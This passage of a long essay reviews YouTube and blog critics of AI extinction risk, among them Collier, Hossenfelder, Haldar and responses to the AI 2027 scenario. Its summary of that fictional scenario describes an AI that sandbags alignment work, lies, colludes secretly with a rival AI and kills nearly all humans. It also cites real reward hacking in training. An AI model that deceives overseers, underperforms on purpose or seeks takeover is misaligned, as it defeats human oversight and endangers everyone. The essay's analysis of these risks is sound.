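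Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published numbers are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. That is plausible, though researchers whose salaries depend on building AI have a reason to guess low.

Numbers also get misreported as people repeat them. Von Wendt's table originally gave 10 to 50 percent as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

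### Deciding without a number

None of this shows that extinction is unlikely. If all three methods fail, the probability is unknown, and a viewer who concludes that it is small is going beyond the interview's claims.

A government that leaves AI alone has still made a decision. Suppose a restriction would cost 1 billion dollars and prevent a catastrophe that would cost 100 billion. On a simple comparison of costs, the restriction is worthwhile if the catastrophe is more than 1 percent likely. Ministers who reject it on cost grounds are acting as if the probability were below 1 percent, even if they never name one. Stating that assumption openly would at least let other people dispute it.

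Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this sort of calculation because, if extinction counts as almost infinitely bad, any probability of it, however tiny, justifies any sacrifice. Pascal argued similarly that even a slight chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't change the size of the danger. Pascal's argument looks silly when the probability is tiny, but 1 percent is not that small, and people insure their houses against less likely losses.

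They are also less cautious with their own predictions. They write that policies restricting AI development are likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their blog AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. Englander agreed that governments should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but thought the policies should also help if it turned out to be high. (Within days a safety show had put out its own reply, Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accusing Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.)

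Another reader pointed out that anyone who quotes a p(doom) needs to say whether it assumes people will try to prevent the disaster. If astronomers were certain to deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection would still be a terrible idea. At the Munk Debate, LeCun compared the risk from AI to the risk of an asteroid wiping everyone out, and considered it that small because people will make sure AI is safe. His reassurance depends on the safety work, so it is a reason to do that work. The reader thought the ambiguity made probabilities for AI entirely useless, since companies try to make AI controllable anyway as part of making a good product. A forecaster could instead give the number along with the precautions it assumes.

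### Vivek Haldar's police state

Vivek Haldar's much ruder video, *AI doomers will doom us*, is mostly about the harm of restricting AI, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns. Haldar made it while Yudkowsky was touring podcasts in 2023, and he begins with Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb data centers even at the risk of nuclear war, which he calls "batshit crazy". He blames longtermism, the view that people who might live in the far future matter enormously. Nick Bostrom estimates in *Superintelligence* that there could be 10⁵⁸ future minds, and Haldar says that a billion deaths today look insignificant beside that number.

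Haldar then considers what enforcing a ban would require. Inspectors would have to look inside every data center. Since somebody could train an AGI on ordinary processors, they would have to monitor those as well as AI chips, along with the factories that make them and anyone who used a suspicious amount of electricity. He expects this to lead to a global police state with no encryption and a "politburo" that can forbid any technology it dislikes.

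This is a serious objection to a policy, but a ban could be tyrannical and superintelligence could still kill everyone. Haldar credits Yudkowsky with "some pretty sophisticated arguments" but doesn't address them. He says near the start that others have debated those arguments and that he wants to raise what they missed. That is reasonable, but a viewer who watches only this video won't learn why anybody thinks AI is dangerous. The case for worrying also doesn't depend on 10⁵⁸ future people, since a 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion alive now amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

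Haldar's examples of people coping with earlier dangers don't support his case much. He admires how the world handled the atomic bomb, but that effort has relied on treaties and international inspectors, which is roughly what he objects to for AI. He also cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for splicing DNA. He says they did so without involving the government, but a year later the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

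### Scarfe's guests in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 several of Scarfe's guests were asking whether language models understand anything. In December, Yi Ma of Hong Kong University argued on Machine Learning Street Talk that they memorize. In November, Llion Jones, who helped invent the transformer design behind nearly all modern AI, had said it might be keeping the industry stuck. Jones's skepticism about AI capabilities is the milder kind, since he is trying to build a replacement.

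Machine Learning Street Talk presents a range of views. On May 21, 2026, the Berkeley professor Michael I. Jordan appeared in an episode called *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*. Ten days later, the channel released *When AI Decides You're a Threat*, with the former congressman Brad Carson. Bach returned on November 2 to argue that consciousness may be an algorithm not much more complicated than the transformer.

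The week before, the science journalist Kevin Hartnett had been the guest on Machine Learning Street Talk for *Mathematics Just Changed Forever*. By then AI systems were solving open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In 2023 Scarfe and Foster had based part of their case on language models being "narrow in scope", and that part no longer holds. The mathematical results don't affect their complaint that Tegmark gave no mechanism for extinction, because it doesn't depend on how good the models are.

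## Two physicists on AI: Angela Collier and Sabine Hossenfelder

Angela Collier and Sabine Hossenfelder both trained as physicists and have discussed AI on their YouTube channels. Collier thinks that what companies sell as AI isn't intelligent but will still do a great deal of damage. Hossenfelder expects AI to outsmart people before long, but doubts that this will set off an explosion of progress.

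### "AI does not exist"

Collier begins her hour-long 2023 video, "AI does not exist but it will ruin everything anyway", by describing AI as a field of research, machine learning as one part of that field, and deep learning as one part of machine learning. A machine learning program works out some of its settings from data, so a programmer doesn't have to write them all. In Collier's view, companies are really selling machine learning and labeling it "AI".

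A data scientist who works in lending answered the video that July in a blog post, *Response to Dr. Collier on AI*. The data scientist agreed that people who hear "AI" imagine AGI, a machine that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, whereas ChatGPT was a program trained only to produce humanlike text. The data scientist added that the profession is no more careful with the word than the public, because its members use "AI" for whatever they are building next but not for what they built last.

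Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the scholarly version of the argument. John McCarthy and three colleagues were planning a two-month summer project and needed a name that would tie together problems as different as programming languages and neural networks. The name also had to appeal to a funder and distance them from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field, cybernetics. People now apply the name to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech or supposedly spot criminals from a photograph. Bender complains that the shared name makes these programs sound like one technology.

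That is a fair complaint about advertising, since a chatbot shouldn't get the credit for what a protein program did. But a vague word can still cover dangerous things, as "weapon" covers both slingshots and hydrogen bombs. The argument for existential risk also doesn't need the word "AI", because Carlsmith picks out the worrying systems by what they can do.

None of the claims the data scientist discusses from Collier's video are about extinction. The ruin Collier has in mind is lost jobs, bad diagnoses and people who can't open a bank account. So the video is a poor rebuttal of the safety researchers, though she may not have meant it as one.

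### Harm without understanding

Collier explains what she means by unintelligent by describing a program that learns from many examples to recognise cats, including stuffed toys and glass sculptures of cats. The program may then call a glass beaker a cat, which Collier presents as a mistake only a computer would make. The data scientist thinks people make similar mistakes, because they too learn most words from examples rather than definitions.

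Her other example is skin disease, which can look different on different skin colors. Doctors learn mostly from photographs of white patients, so they may misdiagnose Black patients. A program trained on similar photographs can make the same mistake.

Safety researchers could use the beaker example themselves. The video-game system failed in the same way when the coin was moved from its usual place. In both cases the program learned a rule that fitted its examples, and nobody could tell it was the wrong rule until the examples changed. Collier takes this as evidence that the program isn't intelligent, but it is also evidence that training doesn't reliably teach a program what its makers intended.

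A program can get out of control and do damage without understanding anything. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program, now called the Morris worm, that copied itself from computer to computer. It checked whether each machine already had a copy. In case an administrator had rigged the machine to report a copy falsely, it installed itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until thousands of computers slowed to a crawl.

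But programmers beat the worm within days, because they could study it and change their defenses, and it couldn't respond. To beat people who are trying to stop it, a system has to respond well to what they do. That takes ability, but it may not take understanding. A chess engine responds to its opponent's moves better than any human does, and Collier would presumably say that it understands nothing either.

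The objection that AI "is not intelligent" has little bearing on catastrophe if it means that the machine has no inner grasp of what it is doing. It matters a great deal if it means that the machine can't do the difficult things a takeover would require, but that is a claim about performance, and people have to check it again whenever the performance changes.

### The missing human check on mortgages

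About 28 minutes into the video, Collier says that banks must have a human check mortgage applications. The data scientist calls this "completely untrue". American lenders must explain why they rejected an applicant, but they may let a program decide. Many have long used logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula whose workings a lender can see, but in 2023 they were moving towards methods that are harder to explain. In the press release that Collier showed on screen, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, told lenders that they must give reasons even if they use a complicated model. It didn't require a human check.

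The mistake matters because Collier presented the human check as an existing safeguard, when in many established methods nobody looks at the individual application. The correction would give a viewer who already feared algorithms more to fear. The data scientist is relaxed about the lack of human review, because human underwriters can discriminate illegally, commit fraud or give inaccurate reasons for their decisions.

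Later in the video, Collier imagines somebody who can't get a bank account because an algorithm has confused them with a fraudster of the same name from before they were born. The data scientist considers that incredibly unlikely and describes a more ordinary problem. Underwriting relies on probabilities, and often most of the people a lender declines would have been fine to approve. These refusals happen even when the system works as designed, and they happened before anybody called it AI.

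### Predictions from 2023

Collier predicted that AI would be too inaccurate to replace workers, but that some firms would try anyway. She expected those firms to be disappointed with the results and to hire people back as contractors or at lower pay. The data scientist thought this sounded about right, though overconfident.

The first part of Collier's forecast has come true for at least one firm. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and in 2025 it began hiring people again because quality had suffered. Sam Altman later admitted that he had been wrong about jobs, which also fits her forecast. Her premise has held up less well, at least in programming, since Anthropic's model now writes most of the company's code. Engineers still direct and review the work, so the model hasn't fully replaced them, but the company wouldn't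 rely on it this much if it did the job badly.

The data scientist's predictions have proved less accurate than Collier's. In July 2023 the data scientist found ChatGPT "practically useless" for coding or writing, because it did perhaps 75 percent of a piece of work and fixing the rest took all the time it had saved. (Programmers such as the one behind Internet of Bugs have argued against AI coding at greater length.) The data scientist also didn't expect ChatGPT to surpass human experts, but by late 2026 its successors had solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

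The data scientist's reasoning for that second prediction was better than the prediction itself. He argued that machine learning rarely beats experts unless it has many unambiguous right answers to learn from. Chess has them because a program can verify checkmate, and lending has them because a borrower either repays or doesn't. ChatGPT seemed to lack them, but a computer can also check a proof or run code, and AI companies later trained language models on such problems. The principle may still hold for work where people can't agree on what counts as a right answer.

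The data scientist also expected some firms to find 75 percent good enough, and said customers would then skip the firm and go to ChatGPT themselves. The data scientist didn't expect AGI soon, but wrote "I don't know the future".

### Hossenfelder and the longtermists

Hossenfelder has a doctorate in theoretical physics and has published more than 80 papers. In July 2025 she had 1.7 million YouTube followers and was releasing five videos a week, according to Hunter's *Sabine Hossenfelder on AI, bad physics, and why science needs reform* (2025).

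Her harshest video on these subjects, from 2022, criticizes longtermism, the concern for far-future people that Haldar also attacked. She says longtermists "don't really care about famines or floods" because those won't cause extinction, and that they find a few million deaths acceptable so long as humanity survives. She also jokes that you are a longtermist if you have ever put away a bag of chips to improve your chances of having children who will populate the galaxy.

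Many longtermists belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. A member of the movement's forum responded to Hossenfelder in a post titled *a critique of longtermism by popular youtube science channel*. The member shared her discomfort that so many of the movement's main ideas came from a handful of philosophers in or around Oxford. The member also accepted a point she had taken from the philosopher Peter Singer, that how bad extinction would be depends on how we value lives that have not begun and may never do so. The member was undecided about another of her objections, that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff could justify almost anything.

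The member rejected the lines about famines, deaths and chips, arguing that putting one problem first doesn't mean being indifferent to the others, that longtermists don't regard a million deaths as acceptable, and that they don't urge people to go out of their way to have more children. A commenter went further and called most of the video a "political hit job" that attacked straw men, citing the chips as something no actual longtermist does.

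Another commenter defended the famine line. Longtermists give famines less attention and money, which is what most people mean by caring less, and the commenter thought they should admit it and explain why they are right. The complaint is accurate about budgets, even if it is unfair about feelings. The line about a few million deaths can't be defended in this way, because saying that one disaster is worse than another doesn't make the smaller one acceptable. The critic who called the video a hit job also noted that Hossenfelder spends its last minute approving of care for the long-term future, provided that people also look after the present.

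Viewers may not remember the last minute of Hossenfelder's video. In *Longterm-ism*, a forum thread from December 26, 2022, MythOfProgress (2022) recommended the video and contrasted "theoretical existential risks" such as an AI takeover with credible ones such as climate change or nuclear war. Another member, who had previously shared articles from the Future of Life Institute, found that the institute's website gave a clearly different impression from Hossenfelder's account. Most viewers would have had nothing to compare the video with. Rejecting longtermism also doesn't settle the question of AI risk, because people alive now would be at risk too.

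### What Hossenfelder expects from AI

Hossenfelder herself named AI as a danger in "Human Extinction: What Are the Risks?", a video probably from about the same time. According to Summify's *Human Extinction*, a machine-written summary, she explained that an AI's interests could conflict with human survival, and that one intelligent enough to sustain itself might decide to get rid of us. She didn't think this was imminent, because the most advanced AI ran on ever larger supercomputers that belonged to companies or governments and were difficult to maintain, so it could hardly escape and sustain itself. She also criticized the philosopher Toby Ord for estimating a one-in-six chance that humanity destroys itself within a century without saying how uncertain the estimate was.

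By 2024 she expected much more of AI. In an essay for Nautilus, she responded to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted that AI would exceed humans at nearly everything by 2027. Hossenfelder agreed that AI would soon outsmart people, mainly because she thinks people aren't very smart. She also agreed that AI would then start improving its own algorithms. But she rejected the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expected to follow, citing limits on energy and data.

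Aschenbrenner thought the most advanced models would need 10 gigawatts of power by 2028, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, and 100 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of a trillion. A typical power plant delivers about one gigawatt. He proposed to fuel the larger system with about 1,200 new natural gas wells. Hossenfelder replied that nobody can scale up one product without scaling up everything that goes into it, which means moving materials, getting plans approved and waiting for people. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent years and 20 million dollars just on a plan for its next collider.

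Data is another obstacle, because AI companies had already used much of what is online, and the rest of what a model needs is in people's heads or in the physical world. Aschenbrenner would have robots collect this data and build the factories that make more robots. Hossenfelder asks who will mine and transport the materials for the factories. If robots do that too, somebody still has to build them first. She thinks this revolution will come but will take decades.

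Early evidence on funding partly supported her. The Stargate project, which OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, was to cost 500 billion dollars over four years. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* treats this as roughly 100 billion a year, a tenth of the trillion a year that Aschenbrenner expected would be needed. But 500 billion is in the range he gave for 2028. The data argument has a large exception in mathematics, where a computer can check a model's attempted proofs without anyone measuring anything.

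Hossenfelder's last argument is a list of failed predictions. Herbert Simon said in 1960 that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky thought in the 1970s that human-level AI was a few years off. But these predictions were about when machines would match people, and Hossenfelder agrees with Aschenbrenner on that question. If the list is a reason for doubt, she should be less sure that AI will soon outsmart us.

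A system that people can't control is dangerous even if it arrives gradually, without an intelligence explosion, though people would have longer to notice. Hossenfelder calls the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence "a serious problem that requires consideration", but she thinks it is less urgent than the danger that humans will use such a machine to rule the world. She also expects governments to take control of AGI once they grasp how much power it gives its owner, though she doesn't say she wants this.

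Her channel is therefore easy to mistake for a dismissive one. *Is the Intelligence-Explosion Near?*, an online summary of her video on the same subject, describes her as arguing that AI beyond human intelligence is unlikely to emerge soon. In her essay, she concedes nearly the opposite.

### 2025 and 2026

In 2025 she talked more about what language models lack. The April blog post *Sabrina Hossenfelder* (2025), which misspells her name, quotes a video in which she expects the next advance to come from "world models". These learn by interacting with an environment, often a simulated one, and can keep learning after training. Google DeepMind's Genie 2, for example, generates three-dimensional worlds in which an AI agent can practice. She thought better reasoning would matter more than longer training. The blogger took this to mean that language models were reaching their limits. They may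 have been, but she was describing a way past those limits that companies were already working on.

That July, Hunter wrote that she isn't an AI doomer. She told him that she uses AI tools, and that one had correctly worked out what was wrong with a confusing claim in a decades-old paper. Her immediate fear was that AI would flood physics journals with even more worthless papers than they already print. She also said the tools are "not truly creative." That claim is harder to defend after AI's mathematical results of 2026, if finding a proof that no human had found counts as creative.

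On September 5, 2026 she posted a video about being offered money to say that AI will kill us. A lobbying group had sent her a finished script that specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look, but it wouldn't say who was paying, and she turned down the offer. This account comes from *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) ("Who is making us anxious about AI"), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. A day after the video, Worrall (2026) covered the story in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* on Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science.

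Outsiders can't check the story because Hossenfelder didn't name the group, but it is believable. She said that people are paying for optimism too. 虎嗅网 reports that the Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on advertisements for regulating AI, while Build American AI, which opposes regulation, offered creators $5,000 for each optimistic piece. Viewers have good reason to ask who paid for a video. But the offer isn't evidence of whether AI is dangerous, and refusing it doesn't mean that Hossenfelder has changed her mind about alignment. Her view changed most clearly before that, between the 2022 video, where she called AI too cumbersome to be an imminent threat, and the 2024 essay, where she wrote that it would soon outsmart us.

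### What physics adds

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by another skeptic of AI doom, describes how physicists at Los Alamos asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, which might have kept the reaction going. The physicists calculated that it wouldn't, with a margin of safety, and they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well.

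Part of Hossenfelder's doctoral work was on a similar question, whether the Large Hadron Collider could make black holes. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the collider produces, and the Earth is still here. According to Summify, she agrees that there is no need to worry but considers this argument flawed, because anything the cosmic rays made would be moving fast relative to the Earth, while the collider could make black holes slow enough to stay. She gives a better reason, which is that the collider can't make black holes at all under established physics.

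She also explains how to set an upper limit on the risk of natural extinction. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction were more than 1 in 87,000 a year, we would have had less than about a 10 percent chance of lasting this long. Even this estimate has a weakness, because only survivors can make it, and we may just have been lucky.

AI has no long record from which to estimate the odds of the disaster, and no established theory rules it out. Physics helps Hossenfelder judge the supply of electricity and how fast anyone can build a power station, which is why her objections to the 100-gigawatt computer are the most convincing part of her essay. She can't use physics to predict whether training will give a machine the goals its makers intended.

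It also doesn't make anyone an expert on moral philosophy or mortgage rules. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter who called the longtermism video a hit job argued that someone who can publish on particle collisions must have understood longtermism and distorted it on purpose. Another replied that understanding takes time as well as intelligence, and guessed that she had mostly repeated newspaper coverage. The second explanation is kinder and, I think, more likely. It also fits Collier's mistake about mortgages. The data scientist had discovered Collier through her video on Gell-Mann amnesia, the habit of catching someone's errors on a subject you know and then trusting them on the next one.

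## Skeptical responses to the AI 2027 scenario and its video versions

Hossenfelder's best argument against an intelligence explosion was that nobody can build power stations fast enough. That argument is weaker against *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which the explosion happens mostly in software while computing power grows at its usual rate. Millions of people know the story from YouTube. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the safety researcher Thomas Larsen, the Harvard student Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' text to make it more fun to read.

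### From coding to takeover

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research, and each model helps to build the next. Kokotajlo and his co-authors express this speedup as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of work with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. Algorithmic progress means getting more out of the same computing power, and they think it accounts for about half of all AI progress.

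| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain has | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, which solves well-defined coding problems | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, which nearly matches top experts at running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, which codes better than any human | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies doing most of the research | 10 times |
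| September 2027 | Agent-4, which beats every human at AI research | 50 times |

In March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each running at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of research, because OpenBrain has a limited number of chips for experiments. By December 2027, its newest AI is much better than the best human at every kind of mental work.

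Agent-4 also has the wrong goals. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and often failed to distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. So Agent-4 wants to succeed and advance AI research, and it regards OpenBrain's rules roughly as a CEO regards red tape. It starts designing its successor to serve Agent-4. The safety team notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. But the evidence is circumstantial, a Chinese rival is two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop.

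In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the government and strikes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart under cover of a peace treaty. Their joint successor finds that people are in the way of its factories, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. Researchers cut the link between Agent-4's copies, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down. They then build models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity keeps control, though a small group of executives and officials commands the superintelligences.

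The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence about the date than its five writers had. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Lifland said on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail, knowing that details make any one story less likely.

### The story on YouTube

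On July 9, 2025, AI in Context released *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), in which Aric Floyd recounts the AI 2027 scenario and suggests what viewers can do. The video had 8.9 million views by December 2025. The average view covered 29 percent of it, so at most about three in ten views were complete. The BBC World Service also made a version, *AI2027: Is this how AI might destroy humanity?*

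Staff at 80,000 Hours, which runs the channel, noted that some commenters objected to presenting AI as a contest between America and China, and others found the video speculative or alarmist. Some also said it overestimated AI, since language models are just "prediction tools" and can't reach superintelligence. Only this last complaint disputes a specific step in the video's argument. The critics were a minority, as 97.3 percent of the ratings were likes, but viewers who disliked the video may have stopped watching without rating it.

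Matt Reardon, who belongs to the same effective altruism community as the makers, objected mainly that the video didn't make an argument. The makers list the story among the reasons for the video's success, because people keep watching to find out what happens. But a storyteller chooses what happens, so Floyd can show how a race with China might lead a company to ignore a warning without establishing how likely that is or explaining why Agent-4 would have bad goals in the first place.

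Marcus had made much the same complaint about the original in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calling it a work of fiction. He notes that people are bad at judging the probability of a vivid story. He then supposes that the plot requires eight independent events, each with a one in 20 chance, which gives a combined probability of about four in 100 billion.

The answer depends almost entirely on the one-in-20 chance given to each step. If each step had a one-in-two chance, the total would be 0.4 percent, and at four in five it would be 17 percent. The steps also aren't independent, since a company with a superhuman coder would be more likely to get a superhuman researcher. And the result is the probability of this particular scenario, not of every dangerous outcome. If an AI escaped from its data center in 2031 without any peace treaty being involved, the scenario would be wrong but people would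 be no safer.

### Does a good coder become a good researcher?

AI Explained, a channel that covers new models and research, discussed the scenario in *AI CEO*, an April 2025 video mostly about other news. The narrator admired the decision to publish dated predictions but doubted the scenario's first major step, the superhuman coder. The narrator argued that OpenAI can't train its models on Google's or Amazon's private code, and that tests leave out parts of a programmer's job, such as getting permissions and dealing with other teams. The narrator also saw no great leap among OpenAI's recent models on a set of 75 machine learning competitions.

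The narrator also questioned whether a company short of chips would let a model choose the experiments when the model was only 80 percent as good as the company's best researchers. The narrator expected the company to listen to the researchers until the model was consistently better. *AI 2027* partly allows for this. In its scenario, deciding what to study is one of the last skills the models learn, and even in June 2027 research would slow by half if the humans left. The narrator and Kokotajlo's team mainly disagree about how long the company would keep relying on its researchers' judgment.

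The narrator's other example is a fighter jet. An AI can improve the design only as far as its simulator matches a real aircraft, and the result must then be tested in flight. That is true of jets and many other things, but OpenBrain's models are improving AI programs, which the company can test by running them. The objection is stronger near the end of 2027, when an AI that is superhuman at AI research becomes superhuman at everything else. The scenario allows about a month for this, which seems very short.

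Newport criticizes the idea of AI self-improvement itself. He says that people who expect superintelligence, if pressed, all say that a slightly superhuman AI would build a smarter one, which would build a smarter one still. He calls this a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that lets them avoid explaining how anyone would build such a machine. His podcast episode was about an interview with Yudkowsky, but the argument also applies to OpenBrain.

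*AI 2027* does offer an explanation. Its forecasts estimate how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and how much AI would shorten that time. Both estimates are guesses, but readers can see and dispute them. The process also doesn't go on forever. Suppose human researchers could halve the cost of training a certain model every year, and would run into hard limits after five to ten halvings. AI that made progress 100 times faster would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. Newport would have to show that the speed-up stays small, or that the limits arrive before the machines become dangerous, to rule out an explosion.

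A safety researcher who also doubts that language models lead to superintelligence replied in the comments on Newport's blog. He argued that superintelligence doesn't depend on self-improvement, because human brains work by some set of algorithms, and computers could run those algorithms faster and on a larger scale if somebody discovered them. He asked Newport whether he thinks superintelligence is impossible, more than 20 years away, or possible sooner, because in the last case people should obviously be planning for it. In response to the comparison with cloning dinosaurs, he said that a talk about electric fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus.

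Brett Hall rejects the step from AI coder to AI researcher altogether. His YouTube playlist "AI 2027 Analysis" relies on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that people are special because they can create new explanations. An admirer has written that language models recombine what was in their training data, whereas Darwin couldn't have derived evolution from measurements of beaks and had to come up with the idea. On this view, OpenBrain could never create an AI scientist by making a language model bigger.

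The other half of the case comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover in ten years would already have made the discovery. Popper is right about the content of discoveries, but people can sometimes predict their pace. For decades, engineers correctly expected computer chips to keep improving, without knowing what inventions this would take. If Popper's argument ruled out all such forecasts, it would also rule out the admirer's own, that AI will remain a powerful tool and that the future will probably be richer and safer.

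The claim about creativity is harder to test. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 weren't in their training data, but a follower of Deutsch could answer that a proof doesn't explain anything in the world. Even so, much AI research consists of changing a program, running it and keeping whatever scores better, and a machine might get very good at that without being able to come up with new explanations as Darwin did.

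### Would it want to take over?

Hall's side also argues that we needn't fear a machine that did become creative, because it would be a person. They say moral progress goes together with intellectual progress, so a mind that understood more than we do should also behave better. But understanding a rule doesn't make anyone care about it. Con artists understand honesty very well and still deceive people, as does Agent-4 in the scenario.

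*Calming the AI Doom Narrative*, a 14-minute video from July 2025, is gentler. The speaker, who works in AI and gives his name only as Nate, is probably Nate B. Jones, who makes videos about using AI at work. He made it for friends who keep asking whether their children will live to grow up, and he says he doesn't mean to discredit *AI 2027*. He wants people to extrapolate from risks they can already observe, such as scammers using fake voices to trick grandparents into wiring money abroad. Families could guard against this scam by agreeing on a safe word.

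Nate disputes the link from ability to intention. The agents of July 2025 worked on tasks set by humans for a few minutes, or occasionally a few hours, and then stopped. He grants that models have suddenly become good at things before, but says there were always early signs. For example, machines had been translating badly for years before language models did it well. He sees no such signs of long-term planning or of goals that arise spontaneously.

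In the scenario, though, OpenBrain trains its models on longer and longer tasks because customers and researchers want agents that can finish them, so the goals don't have to arise spontaneously. *AI 2027* also cites an OpenAI report with early signs of unwanted goals. Models hacked the grading system during training, and some wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. This is far from plotting a takeover, but it is the kind of observed evidence Nate asks for.

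He also compares AI with nuclear power, DNA research and aircraft, which people accept despite a small chance of disaster. These are good examples of living with risk, but people have mostly made such technologies safer by learning from accidents, and in the race ending nobody survives to do that.

David Shapiro is much harsher. He says he started his YouTube channel because of AI safety, wrote a book on making AI benevolent, and left the movement after its members bullied him for disagreeing. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, he attributes three premises to *AI 2027*: that fast progress is automatically dangerous, that alignment is very difficult or impossible, and that people can predict what technology will be like before anyone has invented it. He admits that the scenario never explicitly states the first two. The scenario also doesn't assume that alignment is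 impossible, since researchers achieve it within months in the slowdown ending.

His central demand, for evidence that AI is hard to control, is reasonable. He complains that safety researchers offer artificial experiments and speculation instead. His own evidence is that he found it easy to give models whatever values he wanted, and that Claude and ChatGPT say they care about human life if you ask them. But OpenBrain's models in the scenario also say the right things when asked, and you can't tell a well-meaning system from a deceptive one by asking if both would give the same answer.

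This can make the worry sound impossible to disprove, since good behavior never counts as proof of good intentions. But the scenario includes tests that could separate the two cases, in which researchers look inside the model and question isolated copies to see whether their stories match. If such tests kept finding nothing in increasingly capable systems, that would be a reason to worry less. Those results would support Shapiro's argument better than a chatbot's answers about itself.

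### The changing dates

In 2025, most of these critics could also reassure viewers that powerful AI was a long way off. For a while, the scenario's own team seemed to be moving toward that view. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They had expected AI to score 85 percent on a test of fixing software bugs by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year. By July 2026, with more data, their estimate of the overall pace had risen to about 75 percent.

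The AI 2027 forecasters assessed their own predictions, but they reported the unfavorable results too. AI was helping with AI research less than they had predicted for the end of 2025, so Marcus was right to doubt that AI would be "great" at this work by then. He also thought the delays would add up to years or even decades.

The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) again moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier.

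The big change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

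Their main reason was a report on Anthropic by METR, a group that tests AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind: a superhuman AI researcher may come next year"), METR spent 11 weeks investigating and combined many test results into one score for Anthropic's models. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 a year, 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on this estimate AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and his co-authors calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

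The 1.7 figure is less certain than it looks. METR called the 80 percent figure a guess, and according to 凤凰网, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR also concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence. The forecasters' record is another reason for caution. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model, and they still don't know why it was wrong.

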